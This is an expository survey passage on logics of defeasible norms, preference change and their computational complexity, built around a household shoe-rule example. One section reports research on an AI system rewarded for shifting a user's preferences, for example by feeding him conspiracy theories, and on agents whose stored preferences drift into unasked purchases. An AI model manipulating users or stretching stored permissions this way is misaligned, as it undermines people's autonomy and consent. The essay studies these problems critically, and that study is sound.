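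It makes less sense in Ruth's house. Suppose she tells Ben in January that he may keep his shoes on because of his brace, and in March, after a muddy weekend, she announces that nobody may wear shoes indoors. Ben would reasonably assume his permission still stands. The calculus would suit legislation even less. A town that bans vehicles from its parks does not mean to ban the ambulances that an older bylaw lets in, and its councillors can't be expected to reread every old bylaw before they vote. The calculus works best when one person gives all the instructions, remembers them, and is available to correct mistakes.

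It is also asymmetric, because a broad prohibition cancels earlier narrow permissions but a broad permission never cancels an earlier narrow prohibition. If Karli first bars her husband from learning her prescriptions and later says that the assistant may share her medical records with anyone, the assistant still can't tell him what they are. To lift the prohibition, she has to mention prescriptions and her husband specifically.

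*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024), which presents an earlier calculus, calls lex specialis a "red herring". It argues that when the narrower norm seems to win, there was often no conflict to resolve. For example, "you must cook on Monday" does not imply that you must cook vegetables, because cooking anything will do. It is therefore compatible with "you cannot cook vegetables", and both norms stand. "You cannot cook" and "helping to cook is optional" do conflict, because a ban on cooking covers every way of cooking, and whichever statement comes later wins. Olson's dissertation, which corrects some of the 2024 rules, concludes that preferring the later norm is the only true conflict-resolution strategy in the calculus.

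This depends on how we understand permission. In the 2024 calculus, "cooking is optional" does not imply that every way of cooking is allowed, so it never conflicts with a ban on cooking vegetables. In the 2026 calculus, "you may share my medical records" allows every way of sharing them unless a prohibition rules one out. The ban on telling the husband therefore conflicts with this permission, and takes precedence whichever came first. So specificity does matter in the later calculus, at least where the narrower norm is a prohibition. Olson concedes that the stronger reading of permission will lead to unwanted inferences when a speaker has not yet stated every exception, but considers it reasonably safe because speakers can add them later.

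### The test with SocialBot

Olson and colleagues built the 2026 calculus into SocialBot, an assistant that runs in Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like, and who may know about these preferences. When one user asks about another, SocialBot checks whether the second user would consider an answer permissible. If it can't prove this, it replies that it can't say.

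The researchers tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues designed to cover every permutation of conflicts, preferences, norms and questions in this domain. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He then says "do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and "you may share my preferences about juice". When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say". SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly.

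But the researchers labelled the correct answers themselves, and the label in this example is debatable. One norm is limited to Socrates and the other to juice, so they intersect, and under the calculus the prohibition takes precedence. Many people would take Plato's second statement as an exception for juice, especially as he made it right after the first. A perfect score therefore shows that SocialBot parses the sentences and applies the calculus as intended, which is useful to know about such a complex program, but it doesn't show that the calculus matches what people mean. Olson and colleagues also report that the score is statistically significant compared with guessing at random among five responses, but that is a weak baseline for a program that follows fixed rules.

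The test covered only simple sentences about one kind of action, sharing a preference. According to Olson's dissertation, SocialBot needed 57 specialised language rules to build norm frames about that action. The calculus also handles only one person's norms at a time. If Karli permits the assistant to share a photograph but her husband, who is also in it, does not, the calculus provides no way to weigh her norms against his.

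### Customs that nobody enacts

All these methods rely on events, such as a repeal or a time-stamped statement, but customs often change without one. Suppose that twenty years ago, almost everyone in Iris's new town expected guests to take off their shoes, and that today only half do. The norm did not end on any particular day, so it is often unclear whether a guest who wore shoes in the years between violated it. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what people expect of one another, so it can fade as those expectations weaken, without anyone deciding to drop it.

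Olson's separate method for populations combines statements from many people, and Olson requires it to give the same result whatever order the statements come in. That makes sense for a visitor who spends a day asking about local customs, since it shouldn't matter whom she meets first. But over twenty years, a remark from the first year counts as much as an equally reliable remark from last week, so the method mixes the old custom with the new one. One could give older remarks less weight, but someone would have to decide how quickly they go out of date, and a style of greeting may change much faster than a taboo.

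Customs also tend to change because people break them and nobody objects. A household computer that still had the old shoe norm would record that each guest who broke it owed an apology, even after the hosts had stopped expecting one.

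## Preferences that depend on circumstances and preferences that change

Ruth has always asked guests to take off their shoes, and this week she starts asking them to keep their shoes on. Her household computer can record the new request, but there are at least three possible reasons for it:

- She has learned something. Her carpet turns out to be stain-proof, so shoes do it no harm.
- Her circumstances have changed. She has replaced the carpet with rough wooden boards that leave splinters in people's socks.
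- Her taste has changed. The carpet is the same and so are her beliefs about it, but she now likes to see people in shoes.

The cases differ in what would make her change back. If the claim about stains was false, she will want shoes off again when she finds out. If the boards were the reason, she will want shoes off again when the carpet returns. If her taste has changed, neither the discovery nor the carpet would bring the old preference back. Only a change of taste is a *preference change* in the strict sense, one that new facts or circumstances alone do not explain.

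*A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) uses two orderings of the same possible worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability. Learning about the stains rearranges the plausibility ordering, and a change of taste rearranges the desirability ordering. Desires can also be conditional. Given a, Ruth wants b if b is true in all the most desirable worlds in which a is true. This is the test for "if a, normally b" in a ranked model, with "desirable" in place of "normal". She can therefore want shoes off in general and shoes on for guests in a brace.

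### All else being equal

Many preferences hold only *all else being equal*. If Ruth prefers carpet to boards in this sense, she prefers the outcome with carpet when two outcomes differ only in the floor. She need not prefer every outcome with carpet to every outcome with boards, since an outcome with carpet might also have a leaking roof.

A *CP-net* (for "conditional preference") builds an ordering of outcomes from preferences of this kind. Craig Boutilier and colleagues described these nets in 2004. A net has a variable for each feature of an outcome, and a table of preferences for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. For Ruth, an arrow runs from *floor* to *shoes*:

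| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| floor | none | carpet over boards |
| shoes | carpet | off over on |
| shoes | boards | on over off |

Chomicki, in *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, shows how to turn a net of this form into an ordering. Write x ≻ y for "Ruth prefers x to y". The tables give four comparisons, each between outcomes that differ in one variable:

1. carpet, off ≻ boards, off
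2. carpet, on ≻ boards, on
3. carpet, off ≻ carpet, on
4. boards, on ≻ boards, off

Putting comparisons 3, 2 and 4 end to end gives the whole ordering:

carpet, off ≻ carpet, on ≻ boards, on ≻ boards, off

Finding such chains in large nets can take a lot of computation. Ruth may not have noticed that her ordering ranks people wearing shoes on carpet above people wearing shoes on boards, even though she dislikes shoes on carpet and wants them on boards. The ordering does this because she prefers carpet whatever people have on their feet.

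Ruth's preferences stay the same when she replaces the carpet. The computer just reads the other row of the table and concludes that she now wants shoes on.

An ordering of worlds can get this wrong if the facts change but the ranks do not. Souza and colleagues represent an action by changing the facts in each world where it is possible, while keeping each world's rank. Suppose Ruth replaces her carpet with boards, which is possible only in worlds where she has carpet. The two worlds with carpet become worlds with boards, and the one with shoes off still ranks higher. The ordering would then imply that she prefers shoes off on boards, which is the opposite of the preference in her table.

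### Combining an old preference with a new one

Chomicki's work is about databases, where people often discover what they want by seeing the results of a query. Suppose a buyer asks for the best cars on a list, preferring newer cars within each make. The list has a 2002 Volkswagen, a 1997 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia. The query returns every car that no other car beats, here the 2002 Volkswagen and the Kia. Seeing the Kia, the buyer realises that she prefers Volkswagens to other makes of the same year. The 1997 Volkswagen now beats the Kia, so the revised query returns only the 2002 Volkswagen.

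The two preferences do not conflict here, so we can simply merge them. For conflicts, there is a choice of methods:

- *Union*: x beats y if either the old or the new preference puts x above y.
- *Prioritised composition*: x beats y if the new preference puts x above y, or if the old one does and the new one does not put y above x.
- *Pareto composition*: x beats y if one of the preferences puts x above y and the other does not put y above x.

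After each of these, we make the result transitive, so that if x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z.

Suppose Ruth's taste really has changed. She used to prefer that guests wear socks rather than slippers, and slippers rather than shoes. She now prefers shoes to socks, but has said nothing new about slippers.

Union keeps both socks ≻ shoes and shoes ≻ socks, a plain contradiction. Prioritised composition drops socks ≻ shoes but keeps the other old comparisons, which produces a cycle:

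shoes ≻ socks ≻ slippers ≻ shoes

Every option now loses to another, so a query for the best option returns nothing. Pareto composition at first drops both comparisons between socks and shoes. But socks still beat slippers and slippers still beat shoes, so transitivity restores socks ≻ shoes, and Ruth's new preference for shoes over socks is lost.

Chomicki proves that prioritised composition never creates a cycle if the new preference sorts all the options into tiers. Ruth's new preference doesn't do this, because it ranks shoes above socks but leaves slippers level with both. The computer therefore has to ask her about slippers. If she now also prefers shoes to slippers, the result is shoes ≻ socks ≻ slippers. If she now also prefers slippers to socks, the result is slippers ≻ shoes ≻ socks.

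### The smallest change that works

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats preference change more like belief revision. According to Chomicki's summary of Hansson's article *Changes in Preference* (1995), a person's preferences are a set of sentences such as "socks are better than slippers", and a set of preference relations gives those sentences their meaning. The revised preferences must include the new preference, satisfy background conditions such as transitivity, and differ as little as possible from the original preferences.

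For Ruth, there are three ways to do this if we allow some options to remain uncompared:

- shoes ≻ socks ≻ slippers
- slippers ≻ shoes ≻ socks
- shoes ≻ socks, with slippers not compared to either

Each of these adds or removes four comparisons, and no consistent ordering that includes the new preference changes fewer. Minimal change therefore guarantees a consistent result but not a unique one. Hansson's approach allows a set of relations, so we could keep all three orderings and attribute to Ruth only the preferences they share. She would then prefer shoes to socks and have no settled view about slippers, which seems a fair description of someone who has not thought about them yet.

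Ruth could also stop preferring socks to shoes without coming to prefer shoes. This is contraction, and it raises the same problem Iris had with her beliefs about the town. Socks ≻ slippers and slippers ≻ shoes together imply socks ≻ shoes, so Ruth also has to give up at least one of those two preferences. Hansson's framework also covers changes in the list of options, as when Ruth buys slippers for the first time.

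Hansson (2001), in *The Structure of Values and Norms*, uses models in which a state changes only in response to an input. These models suit legal codes and databases, and Hansson thinks they suit human minds tolerably well if we ignore changes with no immediate external cause. But tastes often drift without one. Hansson also mentions models that assign a state to each point in time, which can represent drift but show less about how changes happen.

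### Moving worlds up the ordering

Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu represent a change of preference as an operation on an ordering of worlds. In Souza and colleagues' version, a *radical upgrade* by p places every world where p is true above every world where it is false, and keeps the order within each group. The result is always an ordering, so no cycle can arise.

If we upgrade Ruth's old ordering by "the guests wear shoes", we get shoes ≻ socks ≻ slippers. If we upgrade it by "the guests are not in socks", we get slippers ≻ shoes ≻ socks. These are two of the three smallest repairs. The method avoids the tie by requiring a more definite input. Someone has to decide whether Ruth now likes shoes more or likes socks less, since her statement that she prefers shoes to socks does not settle this.

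Radical upgrade is also drastic. Upgrading the four outcomes in Ruth's CP-net by "shoes on" makes her prefer boards with shoes on to carpet with shoes off, so she would give up her carpet to keep her shoes on. A milder way to record the same change is to edit one row of the net so that she prefers shoes on even when there is a carpet. Carpet with shoes on is then the best outcome and boards with shoes off the worst, and the net does not rank the other two against each other.

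Souza and colleagues define *natural contraction* to model giving up a preference. If Ruth stops insisting on socks, the best worlds without socks become as good as the best worlds overall. Slippers then tie with socks, and shoes remain below both.

### Whether this is belief revision again

Chomicki holds that preference revision differs from belief revision in several fundamental ways. Belief revision adds a sentence to a theory, and the theory can leave many possibilities open. Preference revision combines one preference relation with another, and a preference relation is a single structure that has to satisfy the conditions for an ordering. Researchers in belief revision study which postulates an operation should satisfy and what counts as a minimal change, while Chomicki mainly asks whether the revised relation is still an ordering and whether a formula in the original language can define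 it.

These differences are mathematical and depend partly on Chomicki's choice of method. Radical upgrade works equally well on an ordering by plausibility and on one by desirability. Chomicki also cites a 1997 result by Mary-Anne Williams that one can revise a ranking of finitely many items while satisfying the AGM postulates.

A more important difference seems to be that no fact makes a new preference correct. When Carl corrects Iris about his house rule, her new belief should match the actual rule, but nothing similar makes it correct for Ruth to like shoes. When preferences change, we therefore need some reason to accept the latest input other than that it is more likely to be true.

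### When the values behind a preference change

One possible reason for a new preference is that it follows from something else the person cares about. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) computes preferences from an agent's values, which are states of affairs the agent considers good. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies.

Suppose Ruth's only value is a clean floor, which socks and slippers satisfy but shoes do not. Socks and slippers then tie, and both beat shoes. Now suppose she also comes to value her guests' ease, which slippers and shoes satisfy but socks do not. Lorini calls this change *value expansion*. Slippers now beat the other two because they satisfy both values, while socks and shoes can no longer be compared because each satisfies a different value.

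Adding a value changes preferences by removing comparisons. If w satisfies the new value and v does not, v no longer counts as at least as good as w. (Lorini's formula has this effect, though the accompanying prose describes the reverse.) Adding a value can break a tie or make two options incomparable, but it cannot reverse a strict preference. Ruth has to stop valuing a clean floor to prefer shoes to socks. Lorini leaves forgetting values and giving them different weights to future work.

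The approach explains why a preference changed, which an ordering alone cannot do. But it takes the change in values as given, so we can still ask whether Ruth's new values should count, as we asked about her new preferences.

### Which preferences should count

An assistant that acts for someone whose preferences change has to decide which preferences to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Any of the methods above could record this change, but recording it does not determine whether the assistant should place the order.

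The objection that a logic of preference change cannot settle this has three premises:

1. *The old and new preferences can require different actions.* Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have.
2. *Formal conditions do not favour one preference over another.* Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make this point about expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. It requires preferences to fit together, but offers no guidance on where they should come from. The same is true of transitivity and minimal change.
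3. *A good change and a bad one can have the same structure.* In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them now, but if he sees them he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. If we replace the conspiracy theories with operas that Bob has to learn to enjoy, the formal description can stay the same, but the influence looks welcome.

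It follows that a description of the preferences and how they change may not be enough to determine which ones should guide the assistant.

The problem is worse when the assistant caused the change. Suppose it judges each action by the preferences Bob has at the time. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, because he does not want it, and each later one gains 100 points. Over three or more steps, the best policy by this measure is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. The respectful-sounding rule "do what the person wants at the moment" therefore rewards the system for changing what he wants.

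Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The final ones | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| The initial ones | Can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
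| Those at each moment, if the system does not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All they could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the system did nothing | May permit only inaction |

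An assistant can change a person even by following his initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry, even though he hates it once he starts.

One reply is to follow the preferences that people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when Ruth changes her mind because of a false claim about stains, but not when her taste drifts or she decides to become a different sort of person, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones. It also does not help with people who have adapted their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

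The last answer in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid choosing. It permits influence if the result is at least as good as inaction according to all of a person's possible preferences. A tutor or therapy program could often pass this test. In Bob's case, though, only inaction passes, and the same may be true wherever present and future preferences conflict sharply. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

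Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that preferences are the wrong target. A general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. The assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to them, and let their values develop without manipulating them. This seems right but incomplete, because we still have to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence.

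However, it turns the problem back into one about norms, which non-monotonic logics can represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest drawing on theories of argumentation and deontic logic. We could write the default "follow the later preference", with the exception "unless the assistant caused it". The objection therefore applies to logics that contain only preferences and changes, not to every logic with exceptions. But the program would need a record of what caused each preference, and none of the orderings above contains one. The exception is also too broad, because it would disregard a love of mathematics that the assistant had encouraged by being a good tutor.

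Later work has mostly tried to specify which changes should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from considering all the information, from changes that an AI system may ignore. Its proposal depends on knowing why a preference changed, which may not be clear from people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test of whether people, looking back, endorse the whole course of events. Used alone, this test would have the same weakness as following final preferences, because Bob the conspiracy theorist may be grateful for his conversion.

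*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts more weight on the person's position than on their verdict. The relevant conditions are that the person has real options, understands the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. Bob's gratitude would not be enough if the system had gradually made him unable to reconsider. These conditions are easier to check than whether a preference is authentic, though a person can meet all of them and still have acquired a preference from a machine.

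An assistant that remembers its users must also recognize when an old preference has lapsed. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, a stored preference for fast checkout can gradually turn into permission to buy things without asking. The survey found that tests of such agents reward them for following stored preferences, but none rewards them for correctly declining to apply one that no longer holds.

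## How hard the reasoning is to compute

Ruth's household has so few rules that a computer could apply any of the methods described so far almost instantly. With the thousands of rules in a tax code, the choice of logic can determine whether an answer takes a second or longer than anyone can wait. *Computational complexity* theory compares problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, usually in the worst case.

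### Classes of difficulty

A problem is in *P* if a program can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning time that never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. In linear time, doubling the input's length doubles the time.

A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is *satisfiability*, which asks whether a set of sentences can all be true together. Given a choice of which basic sentences are true, a program can quickly check whether the whole set is true. But n basic sentences allow 2ⁿ combinations, and nobody knows a method that always avoids an exponentially long search. A problem is in *co-NP* if every "no" has such evidence. One example is whether a conclusion follows in classical propositional logic, since a single counterexample shows that it does not.

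On the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, checking the evidence can require solving further NP problems. Σ₂ᵖ problems have such evidence for "yes" answers, and Π₂ᵖ problems have it for "no" answers. *PSPACE* contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For some problems, no program can correctly answer every case. Such a problem is still *semi-decidable* if a program can eventually confirm every "yes", though it may run forever when the answer is "no".

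A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe these classes differ, but nobody has proved even that NP is larger than P.

### A million extensions from twenty clashes

Suppose Ruth leaves a note saying dinner is in the garden, and her husband leaves one saying it is not. If neither note has priority, there are two extensions. A second, unrelated clash doubles the number to four, because either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other. In general, n independent clashes give 2ⁿ extensions, so 20 clashes give 1,048,576. A program that examined a million extensions a second would need about a second for 20 clashes, nearly 13 days for 40 and more than 36,000 years for 60.

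Clashes between defaults make reasoning hard when they interact, because a program can no longer treat each one separately. To decide whether some extension contains a conclusion, it may have to search for the right combination of defaults. To verify a combination, it has to check that each justification is consistent with the extension, which is a satisfiability problem. This nested search puts the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that credulous reasoning in propositional default logic is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and sceptical reasoning is Π₂ᵖ-complete. *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* reports that this holds even if every default is normal, which guarantees that an extension exists.

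Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008) looked for easier cases in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* by restricting the connectives allowed in formulas. If formulas can use "and" and "or" but cannot express negation or falsehood, there is always exactly one extension, and both kinds of reasoning drop to co-NP. But nothing can then block a default, so this fragment is useless for norms with exceptions.

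Reiter showed that default logic with quantifiers is not even semi-decidable. To apply a default, a program must establish that the default's justification is consistent, meaning that its negation cannot be proved. In first-order logic, a long enough search finds a proof whenever one exists, but no method can always confirm that none exists.

Answer set programs without disjunction avoid the inner search. To check a guessed stable model, we only have to simplify the rules and apply them until nothing new appears. Deciding whether a stable model exists is therefore NP-complete, as *Dual-normal Logic Programs* (2015) notes. If rules can have conclusions such as "Anna or Dan brings dessert", the simplified program can have several minimal models, and even checking a guess becomes co-NP-hard. This is why *Backdoors to Tractable Answer Set Programming* (Fichte and Szeider, 2011) places the main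 problems for disjunctive programs on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### The other methods compared

Rational closure needs many consistency checks but no search through combinations of rules. Each round of ranking either removes at least one rule or ends the process, so 20 rules need at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 checks. Lehmann and Magidor conclude that computing rational closure is not much harder than deciding satisfiability. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, found that methods of this family are generally easier to compute than default logic, and that computing the ranks in advance does not in general improve the worst case.

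The difficulty also depends on the form of the rules. Suppose every condition is a list of basic facts joined by "and", and every conclusion is a single statement or its negation, as in Ruth's three rules. Computing the rational closure then takes polynomial time. The lexicographic closure, under which Ben greets his host, can remain intractable even then. Eiter and Lukasiewicz prove it tractable if the rules also fall into small groups that do not interfere with one another, as Ruth's rules about shoes and greetings seem to.

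In argumentation, computing the grounded extension takes at most as many rounds as there are arguments, because each round accepts or discards at least one. Preferred extensions require a search for an admissible set. Dimopoulos and Torres showed in 1996 that deciding whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, and Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2002 that deciding whether it is in all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

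Belief revision involves a similar search, since Iris may have to compare many ways of giving up beliefs. Eiter and Gottlob found in 1992 that deciding whether a statement follows from the revised beliefs is Π₂ᵖ-complete for most of the operators they studied.

For preferences, deciding whether a CP-net ranks one outcome above another is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking that no outcome ranks above itself, as Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. To show that one outcome ranks above another, a program has to find a chain of improvements between them, each changing one feature. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ outcomes, so even the shortest chain may be too long to serve as evidence, though the program only needs to remember its current position.

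Reasoning is easier with some nets that have no circular dependencies, but such nets cannot express some sensible preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and prefers red wine if the meal is meat and white if it is fish. These preferences are consistent even though each choice depends on the other.

| Problem | Difficulty | Source |
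|---|---|---|
| Default logic, credulous | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Gottlob, restated by Beyersdorff and colleagues |
| Default logic, sceptical | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Gottlob, restated by Beyersdorff and colleagues |
| Default logic with quantifiers | not semi-decidable | Reiter |
| Answer set programs without disjunction: is there a stable model? | NP-complete | *Dual-normal Logic Programs* |
| Answer set programs with disjunction: is there a stable model? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Fichte and Szeider |
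| Rational closure | polynomially many satisfiability checks | Lehmann and Magidor |
| Defeasible logic | linear time | Maher, discussed below |
| Grounded extension | polynomial time | Dung's definition, by the argument above |
| Preferred extensions: in at least one | NP-complete | Dimopoulos and Torres |
| Preferred extensions: in all | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Dunne and Bench-Capon |
| Belief revision, most operators studied | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
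| CP-nets: does one outcome beat another? | PSPACE-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |

All the entries except the one about quantifiers concern propositional versions, in which the rules mention a fixed, finite list of facts.

### What defeasible logic gives up

Defeasible logic is the fastest method in the table because computing its conclusions requires no guessing. The algorithm in Maher, *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, deletes each proved statement from the conditions of the rules. Once a rule has no conditions left, it supports its conclusion. When the algorithm shows that a statement is unprovable, it deletes every rule that needs that statement. It deletes each symbol at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the total length of the rules.

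The price is that some conclusions are lost. Suppose Dan should fetch the folding chairs if dinner is in the garden. He should also fetch them if it is not, because the dining room has too few chairs. Together with the two notes, this gives four rules:

- ⇒ garden
- ⇒ ¬garden
- garden ⇒ chairs
- ¬garden ⇒ chairs

In default logic, one extension contains *garden* and the other ¬*garden*, but both contain *chairs*, so a sceptical reasoner concludes that Dan should fetch the chairs. In defeasible logic, the first two rules block each other, so neither *garden* nor ¬*garden* is provable and neither rule about chairs can apply.

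Losing a floating conclusion is sometimes an advantage, as in Horty's yacht example, where both letters could be wrong. But here dinner is either in the garden or not, and Dan needs the chairs in both cases. Default logic does not really reason by cases either. Without the two notes, it could not derive either condition, so it would lose the conclusion too.

Defeasible logic also has trouble with circular rules. Suppose Ruth and her mother agree that anyone exempt from the shoe rule in one house is exempt in the other, and nothing else exempts Anna. The program can conclude that Anna should take off her shoes at Ruth's only after showing that her exemption there is unprovable. That requires first showing the same for the mother's house, which in turn requires showing it for Ruth's, so the program never reaches the conclusion. Default logic and answer set programming do reach it, because they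 accept only what they can derive starting from the facts. Maher expects that a version of defeasible logic that handles such loops would need quadratic time.

Proving that something is unprovable also requires a lot of computation when rules contain variables. If a rule has three variables that do not appear in its conclusion, and there are 100,000 individuals, a program may have to rule out 10¹⁵ instances of the rule for a single conclusion. Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning*, designed a logic that avoids this. It first lists everything the rules would support if only definite facts could block them. It then disregards an opposing rule if any part of that rule's condition is missing from the list.

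This solves Anna's problem, since nothing puts her exemption on the list. But it causes a different problem when Ben's brace is part of a costume. His exemption has some support, so it goes on the list and can still block the shoe rule, even though a stronger rule about costumes defeats it. It follows from the older logic that Ben should take off his shoes, but no conclusion follows from this one.

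### Why the worst case can mislead

Worst-case results can make a method look slower than it is in practice. In Ruth's answer set program, the shoe rule depends on who is exempt, and exemptions depend only on braces and permission. The program is *stratified*, meaning that no conclusion depends, even indirectly, on its own absence. We can therefore work out the exemptions first and then the obligations, without guessing. Fichte and Szeider list stratified programs among the tractable cases. Many codes that state general rules and then list exceptions probably come close to this form.

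If a few rules do form circles, a program may have a small *backdoor*, a set of statements that makes the rest easy to work out once their truth values are known. For a backdoor of fixed size, solving time grows only polynomially with the length of the program. Such structure helps explain why solvers can handle large problems in classes that are intractable in the worst case. Fichte and Szeider mention uses of answer set programming in seaport planning and in packaging Linux software.

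Maher and colleagues tested their logic on rules from one part of the United States drug regulations, which specify what companies must report about adverse reactions. They used four years of published reports, with 5.3 million cases and 97 million facts. Their program took 83 seconds on 16 machines. They estimate that RuleRS, an earlier program that runs serially, would have needed more than five days. The new program took 5 minutes and 44 seconds on twelve copies of the data, or 1.16 billion facts.

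The figures show that rules with exceptions can handle a great deal of data, but not whether they can handle complicated conflicts. The researchers extracted the obligations by hand, wrote the program for this particular set of rules and treated each case separately. A typical rule requires a report to include the patient's age. A tax code of the same length, with exceptions to exceptions, would be a harder test.

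Speed also matters when a program checks norms repeatedly. Neufeld trained an agent to play a version of Pac-Man under a norm of "benevolence". During training, a program translated the game situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic. A prover called SPINdle then determined whether the agent's action was forbidden. If so, the agent received a punishment. Reasoning in defeasible deontic logic also takes only linear time, which makes it a sensible choice for such frequent checks.

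Complexity results can also make a method look faster than it is, because a linear bound does not specify how much work each symbol takes. Maher's algorithm first rewrites rankings and defeaters as ordinary rules, which can turn one rule into several, and he reports that this adds a large constant factor to the running time.

Rational closure needs few consistency checks for propositional rules, but in a description logic with named individuals, a program must also assign each individual a rank for how normal it is. With three ranks and ten guests, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible assignments. The algorithm in *On Rational Closure in Description Logics of Typicality* (2013) needs exponentially many checks in the worst case, and each check can take exponential time. A cultural ontology that covers many people and customs could run into this problem even if each of its norms were simple.

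### Short rules with no short translation

Some of the extra computation comes from storing preferences more compactly. With 20 yes-or-no features, an explicit ranking would have to cover 1,048,576 outcomes. If each preference depends on at most two other features, a CP-net needs no more than 80 table rows.

A similar result holds for norms written as default rules. For some default theories, every set of classical sentences with the same consequences is far longer than the original, however much time we allow for the translation, unless levels of the polynomial hierarchy that most researchers believe to be distinct are the same. If a short translation always existed, we could prepare it once and then answer every later question with an ordinary theorem prover, which would be easier than default reasoning is believed to be.

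A translation becomes long when defaults interact in ways that no shorter classical description can capture. Having many extensions is not enough to make it long. A sceptic faced with 20 independent clashes has no view on any of the 20 points, and leaving them out takes no space. In a 2000 paper comparing the space that different logics need, Cadoli and colleagues also found that two logics can be equally hard to compute with but differ in how briefly they can express the same knowledge.

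Even a short translation would be valid only for the facts it started from. Classical logic is monotonic, so someone would have to translate the rules again after learning about Ben's brace.

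## What rules with exceptions leave out

A faster computer would reach the same conclusions sooner, so it would not help when Ruth's rules misjudge a guest. Adding rules would help with some guests, but in other cases rules of this kind can't express what is needed, or people can't explain it to whoever writes the rules.

### Exceptions that nobody has written down

Fay arrives at Ruth's home carrying a sleeping child. She can't untie her laces without waking him, and anyone in the hallway would let her keep her shoes on. The household computer has recorded that she is carrying a child, but it still concludes that she should take off her shoes, because no rule exempts someone who is carrying a child.

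Default rules therefore solve only part of McCarthy's qualification problem. Ruth does not have to rule out every excuse before applying the shoe rule, but an excuse takes effect only if the computer has the relevant fact and a rule that makes it an excuse. Somebody has to write that rule, and the list of excuses never ends, so any finite set of rules will eventually require something of a guest whom people would excuse.

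Adding an exception to a theory later is easy. In an example from McCarthy's *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (2001), a traveller plans to fly from Glasgow to Moscow. We need only add the fact that he has lost his ticket, and it no longer follows that his plan will work. But the lost ticket has this effect only if the theory connects tickets with flying.

One reply is to write rules about kinds of excuse. "A guest is exempt if taking off their shoes would cause harm" covers the leg brace, the bandaged foot and the broken glass. It might cover Fay too, if the computer can work out that bending down would wake the child and that this matters. The list of exceptions gets shorter, but the computer needs far more general knowledge to use it.

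McCarthy also thought that a program must be able to refer to obstacles as things. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper, he challenges sceptics to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without referring to obstacles this way. Ruth's program contains only the statement that Ben is exempt, so it can't record that he has some other excuse besides the brace. If it listed excuses separately, it could record this, and Ben would still be exempt if the brace turned out to be part of a costume.

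In the same section, McCarthy distinguishes puzzles from real life. Someone solving the puzzle may infer that there is no bridge, because puzzles conventionally mention everything relevant, but someone who met the six travellers beside a real river should treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. Likewise, the computer could ask Fay whether she has a reason to keep her shoes on. This is probably the best answer for a household, though it assumes that there is time to ask and that somebody can recognise a good reason.

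### Words with no fixed boundary

A plumber comes to fix Ruth's sink, and Ruth persuades her to stay for coffee. The shoe rule applies if the plumber is a guest, but the rule doesn't specify whether she counts as one.

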